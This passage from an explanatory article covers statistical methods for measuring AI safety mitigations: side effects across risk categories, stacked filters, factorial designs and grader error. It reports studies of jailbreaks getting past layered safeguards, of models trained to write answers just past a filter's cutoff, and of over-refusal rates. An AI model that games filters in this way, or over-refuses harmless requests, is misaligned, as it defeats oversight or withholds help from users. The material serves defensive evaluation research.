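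The same problem affects the criteria, since each one applies only if something relevant happens in the conversation, which depends partly on the chatbot's replies. For the chatbot Mistral Large 4, failures on acute harm fell from 77 of 234 ratings (32.9%) to 68 of 287 (23.7%). With 234 ratings, 68 failures would have been 29.1%, so more than half of the improvement comes from the 53 extra ratings. Perhaps the prompt led the chatbot to ask more questions, teenagers revealed more, and the chatbot handled those disclosures well. That would be a real benefit, but a different one from handling the original cases better.

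Selection is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the number of ratings across all the chatbots barely changed, from 8,482 to 8,375, while the number of failures fell by 1,588.

Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any variant of that scenario, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. (Among matched conversations in which the teenager accepted help, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9%.) If some variants exist only when the chatbot sets a limit, a more cautious chatbot has more chances to fail. Similarly, a prompt has more chances to fail when it is run five times and one harmful answer counts as a failure.

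The best protection is to count harm over every conversation that started, including those that never reached the point of comparison. The experimenter can also fix that point in advance, as the researchers did in some scenarios, so that both arms reach it. A third option is to analyse only the scenarios that reach the point in both arms. This is possible when each scenario runs both with and without the prompt, but not in a trial where each person is in only one arm.

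### Training against one risk and measuring the others

SAFE-Teen found uneven benefits but no broad area that got worse. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for side effects of a more invasive kind of mitigation, which changes the model itself. Their method, CrossRiskEval, gives each model a risk vector, which is simply a list of nine scores:

R = (r₁, r₂, …, r₉)

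A higher score always means more risk. Three scores concern safety: how toxic the answers are, how often the model fails to refuse harmful instructions, and how often it refuses harmless ones. Three concern fairness: how often the model fails to recognise a stereotype, agrees with one, or answers a question based on one. The last three concern privacy: how far the model's judgements about privacy differ from people's, how often it answers direct requests for private information, and how often it gives out real email addresses in an extraction test.

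The researchers compared 32 modified models with their originals. They made 18 themselves by applying six methods to each of three open models. Other research groups had published the remaining 14. All the models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Each method targets safety, fairness or privacy, and the analysis covers only the six scores outside the targeted category. For each score,

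relative change = (average after − average before) / average before × 100%

Each average comes from five runs with different random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness in a model's answers. The original and modified models use the same five seeds, so each run of one is paired with a run of the other. A paired t-test divides the average of the five differences within pairs by its standard error. With five pairs, the result is significant at the 5% level if it is above 2.78 or below −2.78.

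Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change in an untargeted risk. Risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45. The balance depends on who made the models. Among the researchers' own, 42 changes were for the worse and 37 for the better, while among the published ones the split was 41 to 8. These are some of the larger changes:

| Modification and its target | Untargeted measure | Before | After |
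|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Unlearning on Mistral 7B (harmful answers) | Correct email addresses extracted | 33.8% | 54.1% |
| Safe Unlearning on Mistral 7B (harmful answers) | Agreement with stereotypes | 19.1% | 48.8% |
| Task Vector on Gemma 2 2B (bias) | Harmful instructions not refused | 19.0% | 29.7% |
| Preference training on Llama 3.2 1B (harmful answers) | Agreement with stereotypes | 75.0% | 29.1% |

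The last row shows how large a beneficial side effect can be. However, the same method often had opposite effects on different models. For example, the preference training in the last row increased the gap between the model's privacy judgements and people's by 28% on the smallest Llama model, but reduced it by 9% on a larger one. The results therefore don't support a general rule such as "safety training harms privacy", and a developer can't rely on somebody else's test of the same method on another model.

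Some side effects appeared only in demanding tests. The Mistral model in the first two rows refused every direct request for private information both before and after the training, so that measure showed no change. The large increase appeared in the extraction test, which measures how often real addresses from a collection of company emails can be recovered from the model. The model also refused every question based on a stereotype, yet its agreement with stereotypes more than doubled. Refusing direct requests can evidently hide what a model would reveal or endorse in another context. Experimenters therefore need at least one test per category that the unmodified model fails fairly often, because a failure rate that starts at zero may miss a deterioration as well as an improvement.

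### How far to trust the 77%

Meng and colleagues found 128 significant results in 166 tests. Chance alone can't explain that many, because a 5% threshold would produce only about eight if no modification had any side effects.

The significance test is a bigger concern. The five runs use the same prompts and the same trained model, and differ only in the randomness of the answers. The t-test can therefore show whether the score changed on those prompts, but not whether it would change on others or whether repeating the training would have the same effect. When the runs barely vary, even a tiny change is significant, and for several of the published models all five runs gave the same score to three decimal places. One privacy method raised a model's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5% to 42.4%, which counts as a harmful side effect just as the rise from 19.1% to 48.8% does.

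The rule for excluding comparisons also tends to raise the percentage. Relative changes are unstable when a harm is rare, so the researchers excluded 26 comparisons in which the starting score was 5% or less and changed by less than five percentage points. This removed rare harms that stayed rare but kept those that became much more common, which is another form of selection after treatment. If all 26 had counted as showing no significant change, the percentage would have been 67% (128 of 192).

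Another possibility is that retraining for any purpose disturbs a model. To check this for four of the harmful side effects, the researchers gave the original models a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems instead. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model and target of the mitigation | Untargeted measure | Original model | After the mitigation | After maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
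| Llama 3.2 1B, privacy | Harmful instructions not refused | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fairness | Gap from people's privacy judgements | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fairness | Gap from people's privacy judgements | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fairness | Harmful instructions not refused | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In all four cases, the mitigation increased the risk more than the maths training did. This is good evidence that retraining in general doesn't fully explain these effects. But the maths training alone changed the scores by between −12.5% and +19.9%. Many of the side effects are smaller than that, and without their own controls, any retraining could have caused them.

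The researchers also looked inside the models in seven cases and found neurons, the network's small computing units, whose activity pushed the targeted and untargeted risks in opposite directions. In the privacy-trained Llama model from the first row, resetting 83 of these neurons to their original activity reversed 95% of the rise in a simplified measure of misuse. Resetting 83 similar neurons chosen at random reversed none of it. Keeping the settings of the original 83 neurons fixed during the privacy training prevented 63% of the rise in harmful instructions that the model did not refuse, and the model still met its privacy target. In another case, the selected neurons accounted for only about a fifth of the change, so they are probably one cause among several.

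### Many categories and few cases

Holm's procedure, introduced earlier for tests of many categories, limits the chance of making even one false claim. That is sensible for a few main results but very strict for a search through dozens of possible side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of claims that are false. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes it as much less conservative and therefore common in exploratory work.

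To apply it, sort the M p-values from smallest to largest and call the one in position j p₍ⱼ₎. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the adjusted value for position i as

q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × M / j for any j from i to M

and counts a result as significant if q₍ᵢ₎ is below 0.05. Suppose the five smallest p-values from ten categories are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.04, and the others are above 0.1. Without correction, all five are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the first four, and Holm's keeps only the first. For Meng and colleagues, who used the 5% threshold for every comparison, the correction would probably remove only a few of the 128 results, because with so many significant results its cut-off would be close to 0.04.

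Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple testing. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in nine subject areas, corrects for the many words tested within each comparison but not across areas, models and measures. It therefore treats patterns across the areas as descriptive, which is reasonable if readers are told that they are.

Any correction, however, makes every change harder to establish, including an increase in harm. That is a useful check on the developer's optimism in the targeted category, but in the other categories the developer hopes to find no change, so a stricter threshold makes the mitigation look safer. Confidence intervals are more useful for these side effects. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals for paired differences over significance tests, and the software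 it describes reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. If a margin is set in advance for each category, as in *SafeStart*, an operator can check whether the interval rules out an increase larger than that margin.

This also makes a broad check more practical. If 300 independent prompts in an untargeted category produce no harmful answers with the mitigation on, the true rate on such prompts is very probably below 1%. A check of this size is too imprecise to measure a benefit, but it would reveal a side effect as large as those in the Mistral model.

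Partial pooling is another way to handle categories with few cases. Instead of treating each category separately or merging them all, it combines each category's own result with the average:

pooled estimate = w × category's own result + (1 − w) × average result

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the category's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories. The noisier a result is, the further it moves towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the benefit with three tasks, one of which has few questions. In an ordinary analysis, noise from the small task hides a real difference between two models, but partial pooling reduces that noise. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) develops related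 methods for results broken down by group.

Partial pooling assumes that the categories have something in common, and SAFE-Teen shows how that assumption can fail. The average failure rate fell by 18.4 points, but failures on indirect suicide risk didn't fall. Suppose τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across categories, is 15 points. With 435 independent ratings in each arm, the pooled estimate for indirect suicide risk is a fall of about one point, which is close to the truth. With only 20 ratings per arm, it is a fall of almost ten points, nearly all of which comes from the results on other criteria. Rare and serious harms have the fewest cases, so their estimates are the most likely to look reassuring because of results in other categories. Experimenters should publish the unpooled counts alongside the pooled estimates, and pool only categories in which the mitigation plausibly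 works in the same way.

### Filters outside the model

CrossRiskEval excludes external filters, so its 77% figure can't be applied to them. The neurons that link one risk to another inside a model don't link risks in software that runs outside it.

A filter that either delivers the model's answer or replaces it with a fixed refusal can't add a stereotype or a leaked address, so it can't raise the rates of those harms on stored answers. Meta's results for Llama Guard 3 are consistent with this, since violations didn't rise in any of its 13 hazard categories.

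Harm by omission can still increase. Several SAFE-Teen criteria require the chatbot to do something, such as ask whether a teenager is in immediate danger, and a filter that is too sensitive to mentions of suicide might block a reply that asks this. A refusal also changes what the user writes next, so later answers in a longer conversation may differ in any category of harm. A filter that rewrites answers produces new text, so it needs the same broad testing as a change to the model.

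System prompts also need broad testing, because they change what the model writes. The teen-aware prompt made none of the three broad areas worse, but telling well-being chatbots to be more validating lowered their safety scores.

How much to test therefore depends on how the mitigation works. For a filter that only blocks, it's usually enough to test the targeted category, harms by omission and false refusals. For new training or new instructions, the experimenter should check every category at least briefly, on the chatbot that will receive them.

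### False refusals in every category

Developers have most reason to expect false refusals as a side effect, but both studies leave large gaps in measuring them. None of SAFE-Teen's 22 criteria penalises a needless refusal or an unnecessary crisis warning, so a chatbot that sent every teenager to a helpline would not score any worse for it. Meng and colleagues measure refusals of harmless requests, but they classify them under safety and report only effects outside the targeted category. They therefore give no false refusal rates for the 11 models modified to be safer, where an increase is most likely.

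Their other results suggest that refusals of harmful and harmless requests often rise or fall together. They applied four fairness and privacy methods to three models, and in all 12 combinations the model refused either more of both kinds of request or fewer of both. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, one fairness method raised the share of harmful instructions the model failed to refuse from 19.0% to 29.7% and cut the share of harmless requests it refused from 47.8% to 41.7%. One privacy method moved those shares to 16.0% and 52.2%. The simplest explanation is that the training made each model generally more or less willing to refuse. If so, reporting one harmful and one beneficial side effect would count a single change twice.

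The published models show a different and less believable pattern. In eight of the nine with fairness or privacy modifications, both rates rose. One of them, DAMA-7B, apparently refused 95.5% of harmless requests but only 8.5% of harmful instructions, which is implausible. DAMA-7B was built on a model without chat training, and the software that detects refusals may have misread its output.

Even a reliable overall rate can hide a serious problem in one category. Suppose a self-harm filter refuses 0.5% of all harmless requests, and 2% of harmless requests concern mental health. If all the false refusals are of mental health requests, the filter blocks a quarter of the harmless requests in that category. An operator who sees only the 0.5% will probably leave the filter on. To detect the problem, an experimenter needs harmless prompts for each category, written to resemble the harmful ones,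 as in the hospital-robot study.

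## Can effects measured one at a time be combined when mitigations are stacked?

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of risky prompts. The rate is 10% with only mitigation A on and 8% with only mitigation B on. An operator who wants to run both has to guess the combined rate. Subtracting both reductions from the original rate gives 20 − 10 − 12 = −2%, which is impossible. Multiplying the relative risks gives 20% × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%, which is possible. The operator then tests the two mitigations together and finds a rate of 7%.

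| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 20% | 8% |
| A on | 10% | 7% |

Mitigation A has an effect of 10 percentage points on the bare chatbot but only 1 point on a chatbot that already has mitigation B. B has an effect of 12 points alone and 3 points when added to A. Together, they have an effect of 13 points. Summing the effects each has alone gives 22 points, and summing the effects each has when added second gives 4.

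The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members, divides the full 13 points between A and B. Each mitigation's share is its average contribution across every order in which the operator could add them. With two mitigations there are two orders, so A gets (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 points and B gets (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5. These shares divide the credit fairly, but they are a poor guide to which mitigation to cut, because dropping A would reduce the combined effect by 1 point, not 5.5.

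The size of the interaction depends on the rule used to predict the combined rate. The measured rate is 9 points above the rate predicted by adding the effects and 3 points above the rate predicted by multiplying them. If the pair had left a rate of 4%, the interaction would have been 6 points by the first rule and zero by the second. A claim that two mitigations "do not interact" is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule is given. Multiplying suits filters better, since a second filter can only catch what the first one missed. But it still assumes that the second filter catches the same share of what the first one missed as it would of the full set.

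### When two filters miss the same answers

For two filters that check the same material, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula for the share of harm that gets past both. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each filter misses 10% of harmful answers and the misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1% get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the second filter removes roughly half of what the first missed instead of the nine tenths the operator expected. If A and B in the opening example are filters, they miss 50% and 40% of the harmful answers separately and 35% together, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61.

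A moderate correlation (ρ) between two filters' misses can mean that one filter is redundant. If one filter misses 10% and the other 2%, ρ can't exceed about 0.43. At that value, everything that gets past the better filter also gets past the worse one, so the worse one adds nothing.

Two filters can also miss the same answers even if they are designed differently, because some answers are harder for both to catch. Suppose half the harmful answers are blatant and half are subtle, and each filter catches all the blatant ones but misses 20% of the subtle ones. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful answers overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that 1% will get past both. The actual figure is 2%, even if the filters' misses among the subtle answers are independent, because both miss 4% of that half.

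Stacked filters cause fewer false refusals when their mistakes overlap. A harmless request gets an answer only if every filter lets it through. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless requests will together block 9.75% if their mistakes are unrelated, 7.4% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 5% if they make the same mistakes. An operator who picks filters because they catch different harms may also get filters that block different harmless requests, which raises the total number of false refusals.

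*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of defence. One makes a model more likely to refuse any request, and the other makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Stacking two defences of the first kind will mostly make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

### Seven safeguards around two old models

Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards to find out whether real ones fail together. Four were the wording filter, the guard model and the two detectors of internal activity described earlier. The other three were a check for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a layer that sends the model several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of its answers. They tested the stack on Vicuna and Llama 2, two small models from 2023, so the figures below may not hold for current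 chatbots.

The question of whether two safeguards fail together turns out to cover three different estimands:

| Estimand | What the test holds fixed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful request, with a separate attack on each safeguard | Whether the same requests get past both safeguards when attackers can adapt to each |
| Shared failure | The exact prompt | The correlation ρ in the formula |
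| Residual rate of the stack | Nothing; the attack targets the whole stack | What an operator of that stack faces |

None of these measures can substitute for another. For example, attackers might get every request past each of two safeguards, but with prompts that the other safeguard would have caught. Shared vulnerability would then be 100%, even though no single prompt defeated both.

On the first estimand, the correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Shared weaknesses could produce these correlations, but so could some requests being easier than others whatever the protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore repeated the test with no safeguard and compared the runs with each other. Those runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Five of the fifteen safeguard pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the typical confidence interval for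 a pair was 0.34 wide. Request difficulty explained 71% of the association by one method and 83% by another.

These results are also no evidence that the safeguards complement each other, because most of the safeguards did very little. Attackers succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard, and of the six safeguards other than the guard model, five had success rates within the margin of error of that figure. When every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, four of the seven passed on the model's own answer almost every time. Two of those four had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. Without the arm that had no safeguard, an experimenter could easily have concluded that both filters worked but missed the same attacks.

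The control needs several runs. On Llama 2, two runs without safeguards correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, and eight of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared the full stack's results with predictions based on the separate tests. They predicted that a harmful request would get past the stack only if it had got past every layer when each was tested alone, and that the stack would refuse a harmless request if any layer had refused it in those tests.

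| Test on Vicuna | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, six layers without the guard model | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, all seven layers | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven layers | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven layers, second collection | 0.90 | 0.995 |

Used alone, the best of the six layers had a failure rate of 0.647. Based on the separate tests, an operator would have expected adding the other five to lower that rate by another 17 percentage points, but it fell by only 7.

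Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers, but chance could explain much of it. A request counts towards the prediction only if the attack succeeds in six separate tests, whereas the attack has to succeed only once against the assembled stack. The joint-failure formula implies that, with no safeguard at all, the attack would succeed in both of two runs on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests, 7 points fewer than in a single run. Attack success rates against the study's four two-layer stacks exceeded predictions by a similar 7 to 9 points. With six tests, chance should lower the prediction even further. Predictions of this kind are too optimistic either way, but the gap doesn't prove that the layers interfered with each other.

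The evidence from harmless requests is stronger, because no attack was involved and the first collection gave the same result in all three runs. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused eight of the 100 requests in that collection. The full stack refused every request that any layer had refused on its own, plus 23 that none had. Two of the layers change what the model reads, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither caused alone.

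### Order and hidden work

A simpler way to test a stack is to switch its layers on one after another. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, did this with DeepResearchGuard, which protects a system that plans a research task, searches the web and writes a report. It has a guard at each of four stages:

| Guards switched on | Defence success rate | Gain in points | Over-refusal rate |
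|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | – | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | 12.65 | 6.39% |
| Input and plan | 48.43% | 3.37 | 6.51% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.12% | 1.69 | 6.75% |
| All four, including output | 53.73% | 3.61 | 6.51% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the safety gain comes from the input guard, but they always switched it on first, when there was the most harm left to prevent. In the opening example, A gets 10 of the 13 points if the experimenter adds it first and 1 if they add it second. The output guard might likewise have gained far more than 3.61 points if Huang and colleagues had switched it on first.

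Switching the guards on in a different order doesn't require moving them. If the output guard were switched on first, it would still check the finished report, but with the other three guards off. Moving a guard to another position creates a different system that needs its own test.

The layer that acts first can also hide how many prompts the later layers would have stopped. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a small model on 720 harmful prompts, and it refused 193 without a filter. When they put their filter in front of it, the filter blocked 698 prompts and the model refused only five of the remaining 22. Adding the filter reduced the number of prompts answered by 510, because the model would have refused the other 188 blocked prompts anyway.

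A total refusal rate does not show how many refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe two protected systems in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. One refused all 100 harmful requests, and its guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. The other refused 91 of 100, and the model made all 91 refusals. One guardrail's share of the refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99% across three test settings that a results table would describe identically.

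Experimenters can calculate this share from stored answers, without further testing, because a guardrail replaces each answer it blocks with a fixed message. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the share shows only which component issued the refusals, and that finding out which one prevented the harm requires an arm with the guardrail off.

### Layers that alter the next one's input

DeepResearchGuard's guards stop the process when they find severe problems, but when they find milder ones, they rewrite the text and pass it on. The plan guard therefore works on plans for queries that the input guard has already edited, so its error rate on raw queries would be a poor guide to its performance in this stack. The rewriting might also explain why adding the input guard halved over-refusals, which a filter that only blocks could not do.

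Training can have the same effect on a filter. As *Don't Walk the Line* explains, developers often train a model to avoid answers that its filter would block. The model may then learn to write answers that fall just on the permitted side of the filter's cutoff, where the filter makes the most mistakes, both blocking harmless answers and permitting harmful ones.

An invented example shows how adding a useful mitigation to a filter can let more harmful answers through. Suppose the filter misses 5% of clearly harmful answers and 30% of borderline ones. Before training, 10% of answers are harmful, and a tenth of those are borderline. The filter misses 7.5% of the harmful answers, so 0.75% of all answers are harmful and reach users. Training halves the share of harmful answers to 5%, but 60% of them are now borderline. The filter then misses 20% of the harmful answers, so the share of all answers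 that are harmful and reach users rises to 1%.

*Don't Walk the Line* proposes the opposite kind of training, which rewards answers that the filter can easily classify as safe or unsafe. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the system's average harmfulness score after filtering fell from 0.19 to 0.04, with no significant change in helpfulness. A test of the model without its filter could have missed this benefit, because the training allows some answers to become more plainly harmful as long as the filter will catch them.

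A single block can also affect the assistant's later answers. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences for AI assistants that store memories from past conversations, using only harmless conversations. One defence blocked three of 750 messages, the same three in each of three runs. The assistant's accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because each block changed the memories stored afterwards, so the assistant was answering from different memories with and without the defence. Even a defence that never blocked anything appeared to change accuracy in one conversation by 9 points, because the stored memories varied between runs.

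### Floors, shared training data and software faults

A second mitigation can't show a benefit if the first has already brought the harm rate to zero. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested an application under four configurations and counted the security problems in each:

| Problem | No controls | Refusals only | Usage limits only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
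| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting beyond its authority | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaking its instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

For jailbreaks, the refusals and the usage limits each removed all 12 problems, so the experiment can't show whether using both is better than using one. Finding out would take more tests or harder ones. The usage limits, which restrict text length, model choice and request rate, also removed problems they weren't designed to prevent, possibly because they cut some answers short.

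In the third row, by contrast, neither control alone reduced the six cases of acting beyond authority, yet the full stack eliminated them. An interaction could explain this, but so could any additional control found only in the full stack. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations only if the "both" arm contains exactly the two mitigations tested separately.

Filters may miss the same things because they were trained on the same examples, but the evidence for this is thin. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the two detectors trained on the same prompts had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.646, but this is barely above the 0.62 for repeated runs with no safeguard. One of these detectors was also better at distinguishing two harmless collections of text than at recognising harm, so it had probably learned to detect subject matter. A direct test would train several copies of a filter,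 some on the same examples and some on different ones, and compare the correlations.

A software fault can disable one defence in a stack without anyone noticing. In Bhowmik's stacked arm, each defence was wrapped around the next. The defence that filters retrieved memories needed direct access to the memory store, which the wrapping blocked, so it failed on every question. Because the program crashed, Bhowmik found the fault and fixed it before the reported runs. If the program had skipped the failed step instead, the results would have looked normal but would have come from a stack without that defence.

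Other faults produced believable numbers. An earlier version of the software treated a safety check that failed to complete as a "safe" verdict, so a poor connection could disable a defence. That version also tested one defence on a different model from the baseline. Bhowmik had reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but later traced 2.9 of those to the change of model.

The corrected software stops if a check fails or a call goes to the wrong model. It also confirms from the logs that every defence returned exactly one verdict on each item it should have judged. An experimenter can also run a simple test on the assembled stack by sending one input for each layer that the layer must block, and checking that the right layer blocks it.

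### Which combinations to test

Seven mitigations, each either on or off, give 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. A full factorial design tests them all, and a fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset. Alternatives that need fewer resources change one mitigation at a time.

| Design for seven mitigations | Arms | What it separates | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one alone, plus the bare chatbot | 8 | Each mitigation's effect on a bare chatbot | The effect of any combination |
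| Adding one at a time | 8 | What each step contributes in one order, and the total | What the same mitigation would contribute in another order |
| Removing one at a time | 8 | What the full stack would lose without each mitigation | Whether a mitigation looks useless only because another does the same job |
| Fractional factorial, small | 16 | Each mitigation's average effect, free of interactions between pairs | Which pair is responsible for an interaction |
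| Fractional factorial, large | 64 | Average effects and the interaction of every pair | Which of the larger groups interact |
| Full factorial | 128 | Every effect and interaction | Nothing among these combinations, but it covers only one running order and one model |

(The fractional designs also assume that interactions among larger groups of mitigations are negligible: three or more in the small design, five or more in the large one.)

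When experimenters remove one layer at a time, the result also depends on what the chatbot does without that layer. Suppose a chatbot's filter sends doubtful answers to a second, more careful check. If the experimenter removes that check, the chatbot could either show the doubtful answers to the user or refuse. Showing them may increase harm, while refusing may increase false refusals, so the same check can appear to have two different effects.

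Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested their own gateway, which checks a language model's requests to use other software. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a classifier. On 25,000 prompts, removing the classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined removal.

They then left the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a constant, such as "harmless" every time. This isolates the influence of the verdicts, because the rest of the system works as before. The replacement could change at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks. The classifier had little influence because the gateway's other rules usually overrode it. It judged 1,342 doubtful inputs harmless, and the gateway blocked 1,330 of them anyway. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier therefore made almost no difference.

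A survey of 19 layered defences suggests that few researchers deal with the problems of measuring each layer's contribution. Sixteen of the evaluations measured contributions by removing or isolating layers, but only one fully stated what happened to the inputs of a removed layer, and only one tested every combination of layers.

Fractional designs save a lot of work, but they can make a useless mitigation appear to have a large effect. If the opening example included a third mitigation, C, that does nothing, a fraction with four of the eight combinations might test A alone (10% harm rate), B alone (8%), C alone (20%) and all three (7%). The average harm rate is 13.5% with C on and 9% with C off, so C seems to increase harm by 4.5 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the interaction between A and B, which can't be separated from an effect of C using only these four arms.

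The smallest fractional design for seven mitigations, with eight arms, also works well only if interactions are small. Mitigations aimed at the same harm usually interact strongly because they prevent some of the same harmful answers. The 16-arm design separates the average effects from interactions between pairs, but it can estimate the 21 pairwise interactions only in combined groups of three.

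Full factorial designs are less extravagant than 128 arms might suggest, because every answer provides information about all seven mitigations. Each mitigation is on in half the arms and off in the other half. About 4,600 answers, or 36 per arm, therefore estimate its average effect roughly as precisely as a simple test with 2,300 answers in each of two arms. (The average effect will usually be smaller than the effect on a bare chatbot.)

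Detecting an interaction as large as a mitigation's average effect takes about four times as many answers as detecting the effect itself, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many. In the opening example, detecting the 9-point departure from the sum of the separate effects takes about 380 independent answers in each of the four arms, by the usual formulas. Showing that the pair does worse than multiplying the separate effects would predict takes about 950 per arm.

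Testing every combination takes far fewer runs if each filter's decisions are logged, as in whole-system tests. If five of the seven mitigations are filters that only block, the other two, perhaps a system prompt and extra training, are the only ones that change what the model writes. Four sets of answers, one for each combination of those two, are then enough to work out the results for all 128 combinations, at least in single exchanges, where a refusal can't affect what the user asks next.

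The same 128 combinations are enough to calculate Shapley values, although seven mitigations can be added in 5,040 different orders. Write H(S) for the harm rate with the set of mitigations S switched on. In an order where S comes before mitigation i, the contribution of i is

H(S) − H(S with i added)

and its Shapley value is the average of this over all the orders. If 128 arms are too many, the experimenter can draw a few orders at random and test only the combinations that occur in them. Each order needs at most six new arms besides the bare chatbot and the full stack.

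With two mitigations, the Shapley value equals the average effect from a factorial experiment. With three or more, the two can differ, because the Shapley value gives more weight to a mitigation's effect when it is added first or last. Only the Shapley values are then sure to add up to the total reduction.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) applies Shapley values to a related problem, dividing credit for an improvement in safety among the attacks used to prepare a defense. Its measure of improvement can include a penalty for false refusals. An operator should probably calculate separate Shapley values for harm and for false refusals, because a single score could hide a mitigation that causes most of the false refusals but adds little safety.

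### Published factorial experiments

Factorial experiments on safeguards are uncommon, and the published ones are small. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) includes a clear example with two Gemini models. The researchers varied the wording of the system prompt and of the user's request, making each either neutral or focused on security. The outcome was recall, the share of real threats that the model caught:

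| Model | No security wording | In the user's request only | In the system prompt only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the security wording in the user's request raised recall by 14.6 points with the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points with the security prompt. The average effect was a gain of only 0.9 points, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the wording made almost no difference.

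The published interactions are −27.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and −30.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of each arises because recall can't exceed 100%. Adding the separate gains for Gemini 3 Flash predicts a recall of 113.1%, so a shortfall of at least 13.1 points was unavoidable. That limit can't explain why recall was lower with both security wordings than with the security system prompt alone. Somebody who had tested each wording separately would have used both and caught fewer threats than with the system prompt alone.

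*The Envelope Layer* (2026) has a similar design for labels attached to messages between AI agents. It tests weak and strong labels, each in genuine and forged versions, to measure how far forgery cancels the benefit of a stronger label. Testing label strength and forgery separately could not measure this interaction.

A mitigation's effect can also depend on the model. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *NRT-Bench* that the same guardrails lowered the rate of successful attacks on one model and could raise it on another.

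Repeating a full factorial experiment for every model and risk category would soon become impractical. With 940 prompts in each of ten categories, testing 128 combinations of mitigations produces about 1.2 million answers for a single model. An operator could instead choose the three mitigations most likely to prevent the same harm and test their eight combinations on that category, which takes about 7,500 answers. The full stack still needs to be tested, including on harmless requests.

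## Can the counts of harm be trusted?

A person grading one answer a minute would need 125 hours to grade the 7,500 answers from a test of three mitigations in every combination. Most experimenters therefore use a language model to grade the answers, as Mock and colleagues did for SAFE-Teen.

A grader can miss harm or see harm that isn't there. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. If the true harm rate is p,

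graded rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a mitigation cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 10% to 5%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Without the mitigation, the grader flags 8 of the 10 harmful answers in every hundred and 4.5 of the 90 harmless ones, so the graded rate is 12.5%. With it, the grader flags 4 of the 5 harmful answers and 4.75 of the 95 harmless ones, so the graded rate is 8.75%. The graded rate falls by 30%, although the true rate falls by 50%.

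Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

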